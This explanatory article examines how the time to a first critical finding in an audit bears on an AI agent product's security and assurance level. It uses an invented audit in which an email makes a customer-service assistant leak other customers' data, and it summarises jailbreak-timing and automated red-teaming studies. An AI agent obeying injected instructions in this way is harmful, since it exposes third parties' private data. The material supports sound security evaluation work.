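# Time to first critical finding as evidence about an AI agent's assurance level

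## What does the time to a first critical finding measure?

The time to first critical finding is the time or effort an auditor spends examining a product before confirming the first flaw in the top severity class. Researchers proposed measures of this kind for ordinary computer systems in the 1990s, and people now quote them for AI agents too. Readers can be wrongly alarmed by a short time or wrongly reassured by a long one, partly because people often quote the figure without saying what was timed, and partly because readers take it as evidence about several things at once.

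### An invented audit

Suppose a small company sells an assistant that answers customer email for online shops. A language model writes the replies, and the software around it lets the model read incoming mail, look up orders, issue small refunds and remember earlier conversations. Together, the model, tools, permissions, memory and supporting software make up an agent product, which acts for a user as well as talking to one.

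A large retailer wants to buy the assistant and first asks for an audit by outsiders, who check whether the product's security matches the maker's claims. The audit includes a penetration test, in which hired testers attack the product with the maker's permission. Three testers start at 9 a.m. on a Monday and have ten working days. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, they confirm that an email from one customer can make the assistant send out other customers' addresses and order histories.

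The flaw is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents by attacking them, lists this among the weaknesses that appear only while the product runs, alongside leaked credentials and misused tools. Testers often have no source code and work through the same chat window as users, where every exchange costs money and counts against a usage limit.

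Whether a flaw counts as critical depends on the severity scale. The best-known scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose base score reflects the access an attacker needs, the complexity of the attack and the damage it does (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016, *A Survey on Security Metrics*). A testing firm's page, *AI Agent Security Testing*, applies a variant to agents. On that scale, a score of 9.0 to 10.0 is critical and calls for an immediate halt to deployment, while 8.9 is high and allows seven days for a fix. If the testers had scored the email flaw at 8.9, they would still be looking for their first critical finding. The critical class is also coarse. *A Survey on Security Metrics* cites evidence that many flaws share the same CVSS score, and that choosing which to patch by high score alone works no better than choosing at random.

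The company in the example also runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reported flaws. The bounty opened on the day the product launched, 190 days before the finding, and nobody had reported this flaw.

### Five clocks

How long did the first critical finding take? There are at least five correct answers.

| Clock | Reading | What can move it while the product stays the same |
|---|---|---|
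| Hours since the audit began | 30 | More testers, overnight automated runs |
| Person-hours worked | 36 | The testers' skill, automation in place of labour |
| Money or computing spent | $9,400 | Fees, the price of running models |
| Attack attempts | 1,150 | The rule for what counts as one attempt |
| Days since public launch | 190 | How many people looked, and how hard |

The three testers had each worked twelve hours by then, which cost $9,000 at $250 an hour, and model use added $400. A script that ran overnight made most of the 1,150 attempts without any labour. With six testers, the finding might have come on Monday for about the same number of person-hours. For the bounty, the company can measure only calendar time, because it knows when it opened the offer but has no record of the hours outsiders spent on failed attacks.

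Published figures show how much the readings can differ. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated system for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to test it. One run against Meta's Llama Scout model lasted about three hours and comprised 674 attacks and 7,727 individual trials. The platform classed 232 findings as critical, an average of one about every 47 seconds, every three attacks or every 33 trials. These averages don't give the time to the first critical finding, which may have come well before or after the average interval. The target was also a model, not a full agent product, and the software assigned severity automatically, whereas the time measured in an audit runs until someone has confirmed the flaw.

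The same paper contrasts the hours it reports with the weeks that red teaming usually takes, and attributes much of that longer time to connecting the attack tools. The reported time therefore also depends on when the clock starts. An auditor who starts it at the first attack will report a much shorter time than one who starts it when the contract begins, even if they do identical work.

Reports of real incidents tend to give only the time the attack took. According to the consulting firm Milliman, an autonomous AI agent fully compromised McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours in February 2026, exposing 46.5 million chat messages. An attacker working at machine speed could make a few dozen attempts in two hours, or many thousands. The two-hour figure also does not show how long the platform had been in service with the flaw.

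The launch clock has been measured at large scale for the longest time. Pendleton and colleagues describe a "time-to-first-compromise", which runs from when a computer starts operating to its first malware alarm. One study they cite used about 5.6 million alarms from attacks on 261,757 computers between 2009 and 2012. The times followed a Pareto distribution, in which short waits are common but some machines go much longer without an alarm. The alarm marks detection, which may come well after infection, and the wait depends as much on when attackers turn up as on the computer. The 190 days in the example have the same weakness, since the flaw may have been hard to find or nobody competent may have tried.

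Julisch (2009) argues in *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications* that nobody can measure "the time required to break a password" without first specifying the hardware and software used to break it. Even then, a result of thirty minutes means little except in comparison with another result, such as forty minutes. Measuring an agent requires a longer specification. Its maker can change the model, tools or permissions from one week to the next, and each change may make the earlier measurement obsolete.

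### When the audit ends first

Now suppose the testers use all ten days, 210 person-hours in total, and confirm nothing critical. They know only that the time to first critical finding exceeds 210 person-hours for this team with this access. Statisticians call this a censored observation. An average over many audits will be too short if it leaves out the audits that found nothing critical. It will still be too short, though by less, if it counts each of those audits as if it had produced its first critical finding in its last hour.

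*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures the time to an agent's first jailbreak and includes censored results. A jailbreak here means that a user gets the agent to carry out a harmful task it should refuse. An automated attacker tries up to ten strategies per task, each with up to ten conversational turns, and stops at the first success. Time is counted in strategies, so the outcome is a number from one to ten, or infinity if no strategy succeeds within the budget.

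The discovery function Dis(*s*), computed from these outcomes, is the probability that a jailbreak has occurred by strategy *s*. The sum of Dis(1) to Dis(10) is a single score called Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. Each task contributes 10 if the first strategy succeeds, 1 if the tenth is the first to succeed, and 0 if none does, and the score is the average over tasks. Suppose two agents are each jailbroken on half of all tasks, one always by the first strategy and the other always by the tenth. The jailbreak success rate is 50 percent for both, but their discovery scores are 5 and 0.5.

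This is probably the closest thing in agent research to a formal measure of time to first finding. But it concerns misuse by the user in a laboratory, whereas the email flaw harms people who never used the assistant. The infinity sign is also too strong, because an eleventh strategy might have worked.

### Resistance, maturity and assurance

The retailer might hope that its figure of 36 person-hours shows how hard the product is to break, how well the maker runs its security, or how far it can rely on the claims in the audit report. A good answer to one of these questions comes with a bad answer to another more often than one might expect.

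Resistance is the effort, skill and access an attacker needs to break the product, and the person-hours are the most direct evidence of it. Pendleton and colleagues define penetration resistance as the person-days or cost a red team needs to get in. They accept it for comparing two systems tested by the same red team, but warn against interpreting it without reference to that team. They also note that identifying security holes does not by itself quantify security.

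Julisch's model makes it clearer why. He defines a system's vulnerability as a sum over all its possible flaws:

vulnerability = Σ P(V) × V_p × (1 − V_d)

Here P(V) is the probability that flaw V is present, V_p is the share of the system's value that the flaw exposes, and V_d is the difficulty of exploiting it. Both V_p and V_d range from 0 to 1. Confirming the email flaw sets P(V) to 1 for one term of the sum. Its severity means a high V_p, and its early discovery suggests a low V_d. Since no term can be negative, the finding sets a minimum for the product's total vulnerability. It barely changes the other terms, and there may be few or many of them.

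Julisch also identifies a dilemma for measurements that depend on attackers. Repeated measurements disagree if the attackers vary freely, but if the experimenter controls them, an insecure system can score well because the test was too easy. A penetration test with a fixed team is the controlled case, so the retailer should care whether these three testers know anything about prompt injection.

Security maturity is how reliably an agent's maker prevents, finds and fixes flaws as a matter of routine. Other measures of time suit it better. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines a time-to-contain, from the start of an incident until an operator or an automatic switch stops it, and a patch half-life, the time until half of the vulnerable installations no longer have the flaw. If the company repairs the email flaw for every shop by Thursday, the retailer learns something about the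 company's routines that it could not learn from the 36 person-hours. OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, introduced a framework in June 2026 for assessing organisations directly. *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the framework helps organisations compare the maturity of their governance with their adoption of agents.

"Maturity" can also refer to a product's performance, which may cause confusion. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) grades products on how they perform at a specific task, from R0, "Research Grade", to R5, "Reliable". R4, "Secure", covers resistance to attack. These grades describe a product's behaviour, and only indirectly its developers' habits.

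The assurance level is a grade for how well supported a security claim is, given the depth, access and independence of the examination behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In its table, black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, gray-box access adds some of the system's internals, and white-box access adds all of them.

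| Level | Duration | Access | What an audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some non-public documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents and incident records; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results |
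| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Model weights, training data and tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

The levels grade the examination rather than its outcome. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor could reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. In the invented audit, the claim that the product has a critical flaw has excellent support by Tuesday afternoon, because anyone with access can reproduce the attack. Supporting the claim that it has none would take far more than ten days without a critical finding. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 resembles a censored observation reported with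 its conditions. It states that a three-week evaluation through a programming interface found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

The assurance level depends partly on an audit's total duration, which may be why people confuse duration with the time to a first critical finding. But a ten-day audit lasts just as long whether the first critical finding comes on day two or day nine. Some assurance work can also strengthen a claim without any search for flaws. One example is a confirmatory assessment, in which outsiders check how a developer ran its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes these from assessments that apply independent methods.

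Brundage and colleagues wrote the levels for frontier companies, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, and the upper levels concern the whole company. The levels are an awkward fit for a shop's email assistant, whose maker may rent the model from someone else and have no earlier versions to show. The hypothetical audit, ten days of testing through a chat window for about $50,000 in fees, would fall short of even AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate to cost $300,000 to $600,000.

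### Whether agent standards use the time

No published standard for agent products appears to use the time to a first critical finding as a criterion. The standards mostly count passed tests. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a work in progress circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines 55 metrics, all of them pass rates. Time affects its scoring only when a test case gets no timely response, which counts as a failure. The maturity ladder relies on benchmark thresholds, and AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes third-party adversarial testing among its controls, according to LatticeFlow AI.

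A pass rate gives some indication of how many attempts it takes to find the first failure. If an agent fails 10 of 500 test cases and the tester runs them in random order, the first failure comes on average at about the 46th case. But real attackers follow up whatever nearly worked instead of choosing cases at random, so an agent with a good pass rate can still fail quickly against someone who adapts.

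CodeWall's *Adversarial Cyber Agent Proof* certifies AI agents that carry out penetration tests, and gives 15 percent of the mark for time efficiency against an expected completion window. A fast finding raises the attacking agent's mark, but the product under attack gets no grade. The much older Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of information technology, counts the time an attack takes among the factors in its ratings of conventional products.

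## Which earlier schemes grade security by the time needed to break it?

Time is one of five factors in the Common Criteria's rating of an attack, and often a minor one. Other schemes give it more weight. Safe makers have long marketed their products by how many minutes they withstand attack, and French and German authorities certify products by testing them for a fixed number of days. Since the 1990s, researchers have also tried to work out how long a computer system would last against a given attacker.

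### How the Common Criteria scores an attack

Under the Common Criteria evaluation manual of November 2022, evaluators award points to each attack according to how much it requires of an attacker. One factor is elapsed time, which covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. Others include expertise, meaning general skill with products of that type, knowledge of the particular product, and the window of opportunity, which is the access an attacker needs, measured in time or in copies of the product.

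| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible in practice |
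| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

An attack's points add up to the "attack potential" needed to carry it out. A product's maker claims one of five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the product fails if any attack succeeds with fewer points than that level requires.

| Total of a successful attack | Attack potential required | Highest level the product can still meet |
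|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The testers confirmed the email flaw from the invented audit 30 hours after they started, which is more than a day but less than a week, so elapsed time scores 1 point. They knew how such assistants behave but devised no new technique, so they count as proficient, which scores 3. The other three factors score 0 because the testers had no inside information, anyone may email a shop as often as they like, and a laptop with a simple script is standard equipment. The total is 4, so the product fails at every level.

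A second evaluator could reach a very different total from the same 30 hours. Suppose she classes the testers as experts (6) and their overnight script as specialised equipment (4). She also thinks the shops might notice the repeated attempts, and the attacker needs access for more than a day, so she rates the window of opportunity as moderate (4). With the one point for time, the total is 15, and the product now meets AVA_VAN.3.

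The time would have to change a great deal to have a comparable effect. If the first evaluator's other ratings stayed the same, the product would reach AVA_VAN.2 only if the attack took more than a month. A finding on the last day of the ten-day audit would earn 2 points instead of 1, a smaller difference than that between a layman and a proficient attacker. Even an attack lasting more than six months gets only 19 points for its duration, which is not enough by itself for High. But an attack that took an afternoon could still score 26 if it required several experts with critical inside knowledge and bespoke equipment.

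The manual includes a worked example of how a calculated time becomes points. Users choose a pass number with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. In the worst case it has only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. An average successful attack therefore takes 2,513 guesses. The system's lockout rule allows 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours, and a layman could get in within days. The manual gives this attack 1 point, although its table seems to give 2, one for the time and one for easy access.

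The manual describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them to the technology. Its basic model leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely chance events, though an evaluator may cite chance to justify a different rating. This omission probably matters more for agents than for most products, because the same malicious email can fail against an agent many times and then work.

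Smartcard evaluators use a refined version of the method. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, scores identifying an attack separately from exploiting it. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another card with written instructions. The same amount of time usually adds more points in exploitation than in identification. For example, a period between a day and a week adds 2 points in identification and 4 in exploitation. An exploitation that takes less than an hour adds no points for time.

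The time to a first critical finding mostly measures identification. The email flaw would get 2 points for that phase and none for exploitation, since anyone with the text could resend it in minutes. ENISA also has evaluators estimate how long the attack would take, which may differ from the time they spent on it. After a date set by the certification body, the work of inventing a new technique no longer earns points for an attack that reuses it, so a product's rating can fall even if the product hasn't changed.

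### Fixing the time in advance

Fixed-time certification schemes set the length of the test in advance. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced the first, called CSPN, and Germany's BSI followed in 2021 with BSZ. ANSSI and BSI's *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* explains that the testing laboratory and the certification body agree on a budget of 15 to 60 person-days, based on the strength of the expected attacker and the product's complexity and range of features. The invented audit, with three testers working for ten days, would take 30 person-days, which is within that range.

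The maker supplies a description, about ten pages long, of the product's security features and cannot change the version under test. The testers don't have time to examine everything, so they concentrate on the features that are most critical, most exposed or most prone to error, and revise their plan as results come in. The two agencies have recognised most of each other's certificates since June 2022, under an agreement that initially ran for two years.

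The verdict depends on what the testers find within the budget, and a serious flaw is no more acceptable if they find it on the last day. The certificate therefore gives a buyer a yes or no at a fixed point instead of the time to a first critical finding. The strength of a yes as evidence depends on how likely those testers were to find a flaw in that time.

The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), sets out a common method for such schemes. A scheme's designers first assess the risks in their field. They then decide which attack potential corresponds to each of the three assurance levels in EU law (basic, substantial and high), and choose the tests and the number of days accordingly. Penetration testing is compulsory only at the high level.

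According to the standard, fixed-time schemes are unlikely to cope with attackers of Moderate or High potential, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to keep up with them. This seriously limits attempts to certify an agent against a capable adversary in a few weeks. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026), incorporates an amendment and has been valid since 15 July 2026, but its stated scope is the same as in 2022.

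### Minutes on a safe

Burglary safes carry the oldest ratings of this kind. A TL-15 or TL-30 label means the safe must resist an attack with tools for 15 or 30 minutes of "net working time", according to Safe & Vault Store, an American retailer. The clock stops whenever the testers put down their tools, so the rating excludes planning and rest. An agent audit has no obvious equivalent of net working time, since much of the work is thinking about what to try next.

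The US government rates its vault doors in person-time, with separate ratings for different kinds of entry. The doors in the DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* resist surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and forced entry for 10 man-minutes. In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) explains that surreptitious entry leaves no evidence, covert entry leaves traces that only an expert inspection might reveal, and forced entry leaves obvious damage. The same door therefore lasts 120 times as long against an intruder who must leave no trace as against one who doesn't care. An agent product could likewise have separate times for attackers who have to avoid the shop's attention and those who don't.

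Blaze, a computer scientist, admires how precisely the safe trade defines its attackers, but he considers its ratings useful mainly for comparing safes, not as bounds in the sense used in information security. They cannot be lower bounds on the time a burglar needs, because someone may invent a better tool after the test. They are not much use as upper bounds either, because laboratory testers have excellent equipment and conditions that a burglar would rarely have. Some government containers are rated at zero minutes against force, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or longer.

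Even that use relies on break times staying stable, which they don't for agents. Steel has well-understood physical properties, so a safe that takes half an hour to drill today will take roughly half an hour tomorrow. But most of the 36 person-hours spent on the email assistant went into searching, and the next attacker can skip the search.

Time alone isn't enough for the safe industry either. A white paper from ESSA, a European association for security products, compares grading safes by construction rules, by time, by the tools used and by risk. A purely time-based grade doesn't account for which tool the attacker uses. The risk approach is closer to the Common Criteria's points than to a measurement of time. It considers how likely a burglar is to use a given tool, given the noise, danger and knowledge involved, and expresses the result in units.

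### From safes to computers

In the 1990s, researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recorded what they did. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divided the intrusion process into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. Successes should be rare in the learning phase, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any to luck. In the standard phase, breaches came more often, and the times between them fitted an exponential distribution.

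An exponential distribution implies a constant rate, so the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long the attackers have gone without one. Engineers use this distribution for components that fail at random, so the result suggested that they could treat security much like reliability. But the time to a first finding, unlike the time to later ones, includes the learning phase. An auditor who had tested a dozen similar email assistants would have had less to learn and might have needed far fewer than 36 person-hours.

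McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, tried to calculate the time without staging an attack. They were studying a small industrial control system, and their model combines three cases:

- The attacker already has a working exploit, meaning a ready-made means of attack, for one of the known flaws. This takes one day on average, with times following a beta distribution.
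- The system has known flaws, but the attacker must find or write an exploit. Each try takes 5.8 days on average, and the times follow a gamma distribution.
- No known flaw is usable, so the attacker waits for a new one or looks for it. New flaws appear at a constant rate, which gives an exponential distribution.

The probability of the first case is

P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

where v is the number of known flaws in the component, m the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k the 9,447 vulnerabilities then in a public database. McQueen and colleagues set m at 50 for a novice and 450 for an expert. The expected time to compromise is then

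T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times in the three cases and u is the probability that this attacker can use none of the known flaws. The model assumes that an expert can exploit any flaw, so u is zero and one try is enough. For a component with 19 known flaws, P₁ is about 0.60, and the expert needs 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days.

The most vulnerable component in the case study had 19 such flaws before a security upgrade and 11 afterwards. McQueen and colleagues estimated these times in days, and added the hypothetical case of no known flaws:

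| Known flaws | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 55.5 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 11 | 79.1 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 193.4 | 92.0 | 45.9 | 21.0 |

The upgrade removed 86 percent of the flaws in the whole system, but the expert needed less than a day longer to get in. The system was only as strong as its weakest component, much as a single attack that takes little effort is enough to fail a Common Criteria evaluation. McQueen and colleagues put the increase in time at 13 to 30 percent, though their figures for the novice give 43 percent. The attacker's skill made a far larger difference, with the novice needing 19 times as long as the expert on the original system.

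The expert's 21 days in the bottom row combine an average wait of about 15 days for a new vulnerability with 5.8 days for an exploit. New operating system vulnerabilities appear about every 30 days on average, and the wait is half that because the attacker arrives at a random moment. Any component with no known flaws would get the same 21 days, whether its makers had been careful or nobody had examined it.

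McQueen and colleagues chose one day for the first case "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because the Swedish experiments suggested that two nonprofessional attackers needed about four hours on average. They based the share of flaws that each class of attacker could exploit on one expert's assessment of 20 vulnerabilities. They also assumed that exploits are spread evenly over all vulnerabilities, which they call incorrect.

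Leversage and Byres (2008) focused more on the attacker's route in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*. Their method divides a map of the target into zones and predicts the attacker's strategy from biological models of predators. It represents that strategy as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and estimates the time spent in each. The result is a time-to-compromise interval for an attacker of a given skill. Leversage and Byres present it as a comparative measure that draws on physical security, and Blaze would also use a safe's rating for comparison.

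### Are such numbers valid?

In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed research on quantifying security from 1981 to 2008 and concluded that the validity of most methods remained unclear. Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics and reliability engineering but had seldom checked the results against data from systems in use. Many of their assumptions also came from those fields, but attackers, unlike failing components, can choose when to act and learn from earlier attempts.

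Researchers at LAAS, a French laboratory, developed a security measure called mean effort to failure and found that one version responded well to important changes in a system's security. They still asked whether the model was valid in the real world, and wrote "We need real data!"

Defenders of measurement reply that organisations have to make decisions anyway. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, point out that a penetration test produces a list of weaknesses, which helps with repairs, but a manager choosing between two defences or justifying a budget needs comparable measurements. They propose expressing everything as a cost in dollars, and admit that accurate inputs are hard to find for their model and for all earlier ones like it. They recommend a sensitivity analysis, which they found researchers rarely do, to identify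 the inputs that affect the result most and show where better data would help.

Others defend the numbers as a way to compare products. An estimate of 2.9 days may be badly wrong, but if the same error affects two products equally, their ranking is still correct. This argument is reasonable when the same team tests similar products, as in the UK AI Security Institute's timings of attacks on successive AI models. It is weaker for McQueen's model. He and his colleagues suspect that attackers are far more likely to have exploits for flaws found on many systems. If so, the model overestimates the time needed to compromise a popular product relative to an obscure one, and could rank the two in the wrong order.

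Another response is to repair the models. In *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018), Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski consider time to compromise successful in practice, but they found mathematical and methodological shortcomings in McQueen's version and proposed a revised one.

Collecting the missing data is probably the best answer to Verendel. Hannes Holm did this in 2014 with the large study of malware alarms that Pendleton and colleagues cite. He tested the common assumption that intrusions arrive at a constant rate, and found that a log-normal distribution fitted the times between them better. The time between intrusions on the same computer also tended to shorten with each intrusion.

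The times to first intrusion fitted a Pareto distribution, under which the rate of first intrusions is inversely proportional to the time already survived. The rate among computers that have gone twelve months without an alarm is therefore half the rate at six months. Individual computers need not have become safer, since the most exposed ones may have been compromised early and left the group. Most of Holm's alarms also came from ordinary malware, which is a poor proxy for three hired testers working to a deadline.

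## What can one discovery time reveal about the flaws in a product?

The flaws in a product differ in how exposed they are, much as the computers in Holm's study did. An auditor tends to find the easy ones early and may never find the hard ones. The time to the first critical finding gives a rough estimate of how quickly this auditor can find critical flaws in the product's current state, but it is very weak evidence of how many there are.

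### A rate for each flaw

Suppose a product has several critical flaws, and an auditor comes across flaw *i* at a steady rate of λᵢ per hour of work. A flaw with a rate of 0.5 takes two hours to find on average, and one with a rate of 0.01 takes a hundred. The chance that flaw *i* is still undiscovered after *t* hours is e^(−λᵢt). If finding one flaw makes no difference to finding another, the chance that all of them are still undiscovered is the product of these terms, e^(−Λt), where

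Λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

This sum, Λ, is the discovery rate, the expected number of findings per hour for this auditor at this moment. The time to the first critical finding, in auditor-hours, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/Λ. This distribution depends on the individual rates only through their sum.

Suppose one product has a single easy flaw, which auditors find at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and another has fifty hard flaws with rates of 0.01 each, which also add up to 0.5. The time to the first finding has the same distribution for both products, with an average of two hours, so even a thousand auditors couldn't tell the products apart if they reported only their first times. They could easily do so if they reported which flaw they had found, because any two auditors would always find the same flaw in the first product but would do so only one time in fifty in the second.

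The difference matters once the maker fixes the flaw. The first product now has no flaws left. In the second, the discovery rate has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49 per hour, so the next finding takes 2.04 hours on average instead of 2. The National Academies, discussing the reliability of defence systems with many parts, say that such a repair returns the system to a state approximately "as bad as old". Finding all fifty flaws would take the auditor about 450 hours on average, including 100 for the last one.

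Real products probably fall between these two. A flaw's rate is one way to express its discoverability, or how easy it is to find. Researchers have rarely been able to measure discoverability. Meyers, Almassari and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition*, point out that the usual scoring systems rely on subjective judgement, and cite a study of 491 zero-day vulnerabilities that could establish the discovery date for only 15.

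Meyers and colleagues use data from a contest in which ten student teams attacked separate copies of a fictional bank's network for 13 hours. The teams made 98 discoveries of 37 different flaws. All ten teams found two of the flaws, but 16 flaws were each found by only one team. If each flaw's discovery rate were constant and the teams equally good, a flaw found by eight of the ten teams would have a rate of about 0.12 per team-hour, so a team would take 8 hours on average to find it. A flaw found by a single team would have a rate of about 0.008 and take 123 hours on average. The true spread is probably wider, because flaws that no team found don't appear in the data, and Meyers and colleagues don't know how many flaws the organisers planted.

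### How precise is one time?

A single time also gives a poor estimate of the discovery rate, because exponential waiting times vary so much. If the first critical finding comes after 2 hours, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean discovery time runs from 0.54 to 79 hours, a factor of about 146. With a mean of 79 hours, a finding would come that early 2.5 percent of the time, and with a mean of 0.54 hours, the first finding would take at least that long 2.5 percent of the time.

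The ratio is the same for any discovery time. In the invented audit, the email assistant's first critical finding came at 36 person-hours, so the mean could be anywhere from about 10 to 1,400 person-hours.

More auditors would narrow the range, provided that each works alone on a fresh copy of the product and continues until their own first critical finding. If their times average 2 hours, the limits are:

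| Independent auditors | 95 percent limits for the mean | Ratio of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 to 79 hours | 146 |
| 2 | 0.72 to 16.5 hours | 23 |
| 5 | 0.98 to 6.2 hours | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 4.2 hours | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.3 to 3.3 hours | 2.4 |

The retailer's three testers shared their work and had one first finding between them, so they count as a single auditor here. The first few extra auditors reduce the ratio the most. Going from one auditor to five cuts it by a factor of 23, while going from five to twenty cuts it by a factor of less than three.

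### Telling a weak product from a strong one

A buyer may not need a precise estimate. Perhaps the question is only whether a product belongs with the weak ones, which yield a critical finding after 8 hours on average, or with the strong ones, which take 80. One time can be fairly good evidence for that. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed time is for each kind of product, is

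(1/8)e^(−t/8) ÷ (1/80)e^(−t/80) = 10e^(−0.1125t)

A finding at 2 hours favours "weak" by about 8 to 1, and a finding at 40 hours favours "strong" by about 9 to 1. The evidence is balanced at about 20.5 hours. The email assistant's time of 36 hours would favour "strong" by nearly 6 to 1, even though the assistant can leak customers' addresses, because a "strong" product in this sense still has at least one critical flaw.

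Early findings are weaker evidence than late ones. Even a finding in the first minute favours "weak" by no more than 10 to 1, because strong products sometimes fail early too. The evidence for "strong" has no such limit, and a first finding at 80 hours favours it by about 810 to 1. If a buyer called a product weak when its first finding came before 20.5 hours and strong otherwise, the buyer would misjudge about 23 percent of strong products and 8 percent of weak ones.

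The buyer's conclusion should also depend on how common weak products are. If nine in ten products of this type are strong, a finding at 2 hours raises the probability that this one is weak from 10 percent to about 47 percent, so it is still slightly more likely to be strong than weak.

### The effect of earlier testing

The calculation so far leaves out any testing the maker did before the audit. That testing removes the flaws that are easy to find first, which changes how to interpret the auditor's discovery time.

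*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) sets out to explain why the failure rates of large programs fall so slowly with testing. In records from IBM's mainframe operating systems, the failure rate was roughly *k*/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *k* is a constant for the program, so halving the failure rate requires doubling the total amount of testing. One might expect a much faster, exponential decline, because the chance that any one bug survives testing falls exponentially.

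The slow decline comes from adding up many bugs with very different rates. After *t* hours, a bug with rate λ contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate, which is its rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there. Suppose the bugs are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many between 0.01 and 0.1 per hour as between 0.001 and 0.01. Their density at rate λ is then *k*/λ, and the total failure rate is

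∫ λ × (k/λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = k ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = k/t

After testing for a time *t*, testers have removed most of the bugs with rates well above 1/*t* and are unlikely to have found those with rates well below it. New findings therefore come mainly from bugs with rates near 1/*t*.

A single flaw's contribution, λe^(−λt), is never more than about 0.37/*t*, so fifty flaws can't yield more than about 0.18 findings per hour after 100 hours of testing, whatever their individual rates. The product with fifty hard flaws reaches exactly this limit. Brady and colleagues prove a more general result and relate it to Murphy's law, in the sense that testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with passing the tests.

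If a product's failure rate after *t* hours of testing is *k*/*t*, the next finding takes *t*/*k* hours on average. An auditor could expect to wait 36 hours if *k* is 10 and the product has already had 360 hours of similar testing. The expected wait would be the same for a much worse product, with a *k* of 100, after 3,600 hours. The two products are equally resistant to this auditor at that moment, but the second has many more hard-to-find flaws left. A buyer who wants to interpret the time should ask the maker how much testing came before it.

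The earlier testing has to be similar because testers concentrate on what they know. Brady and colleagues report from experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and that the next tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly. They conclude that a tester's failure times reveal almost nothing about how the program will perform for a customer who uses it differently. A maker who has tested an email assistant for thousands of hours, but only for rude replies, may still be at the start of the curve for prompt injection.

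Their result applies to bugs of a single severity class if the definition of the class stays the same and the class contains enough bugs for statistics to work. Critical flaws may not meet the second condition. A small agent product might have only two or three, and the time between findings would then depend on those particular flaws rather than follow a smooth curve.

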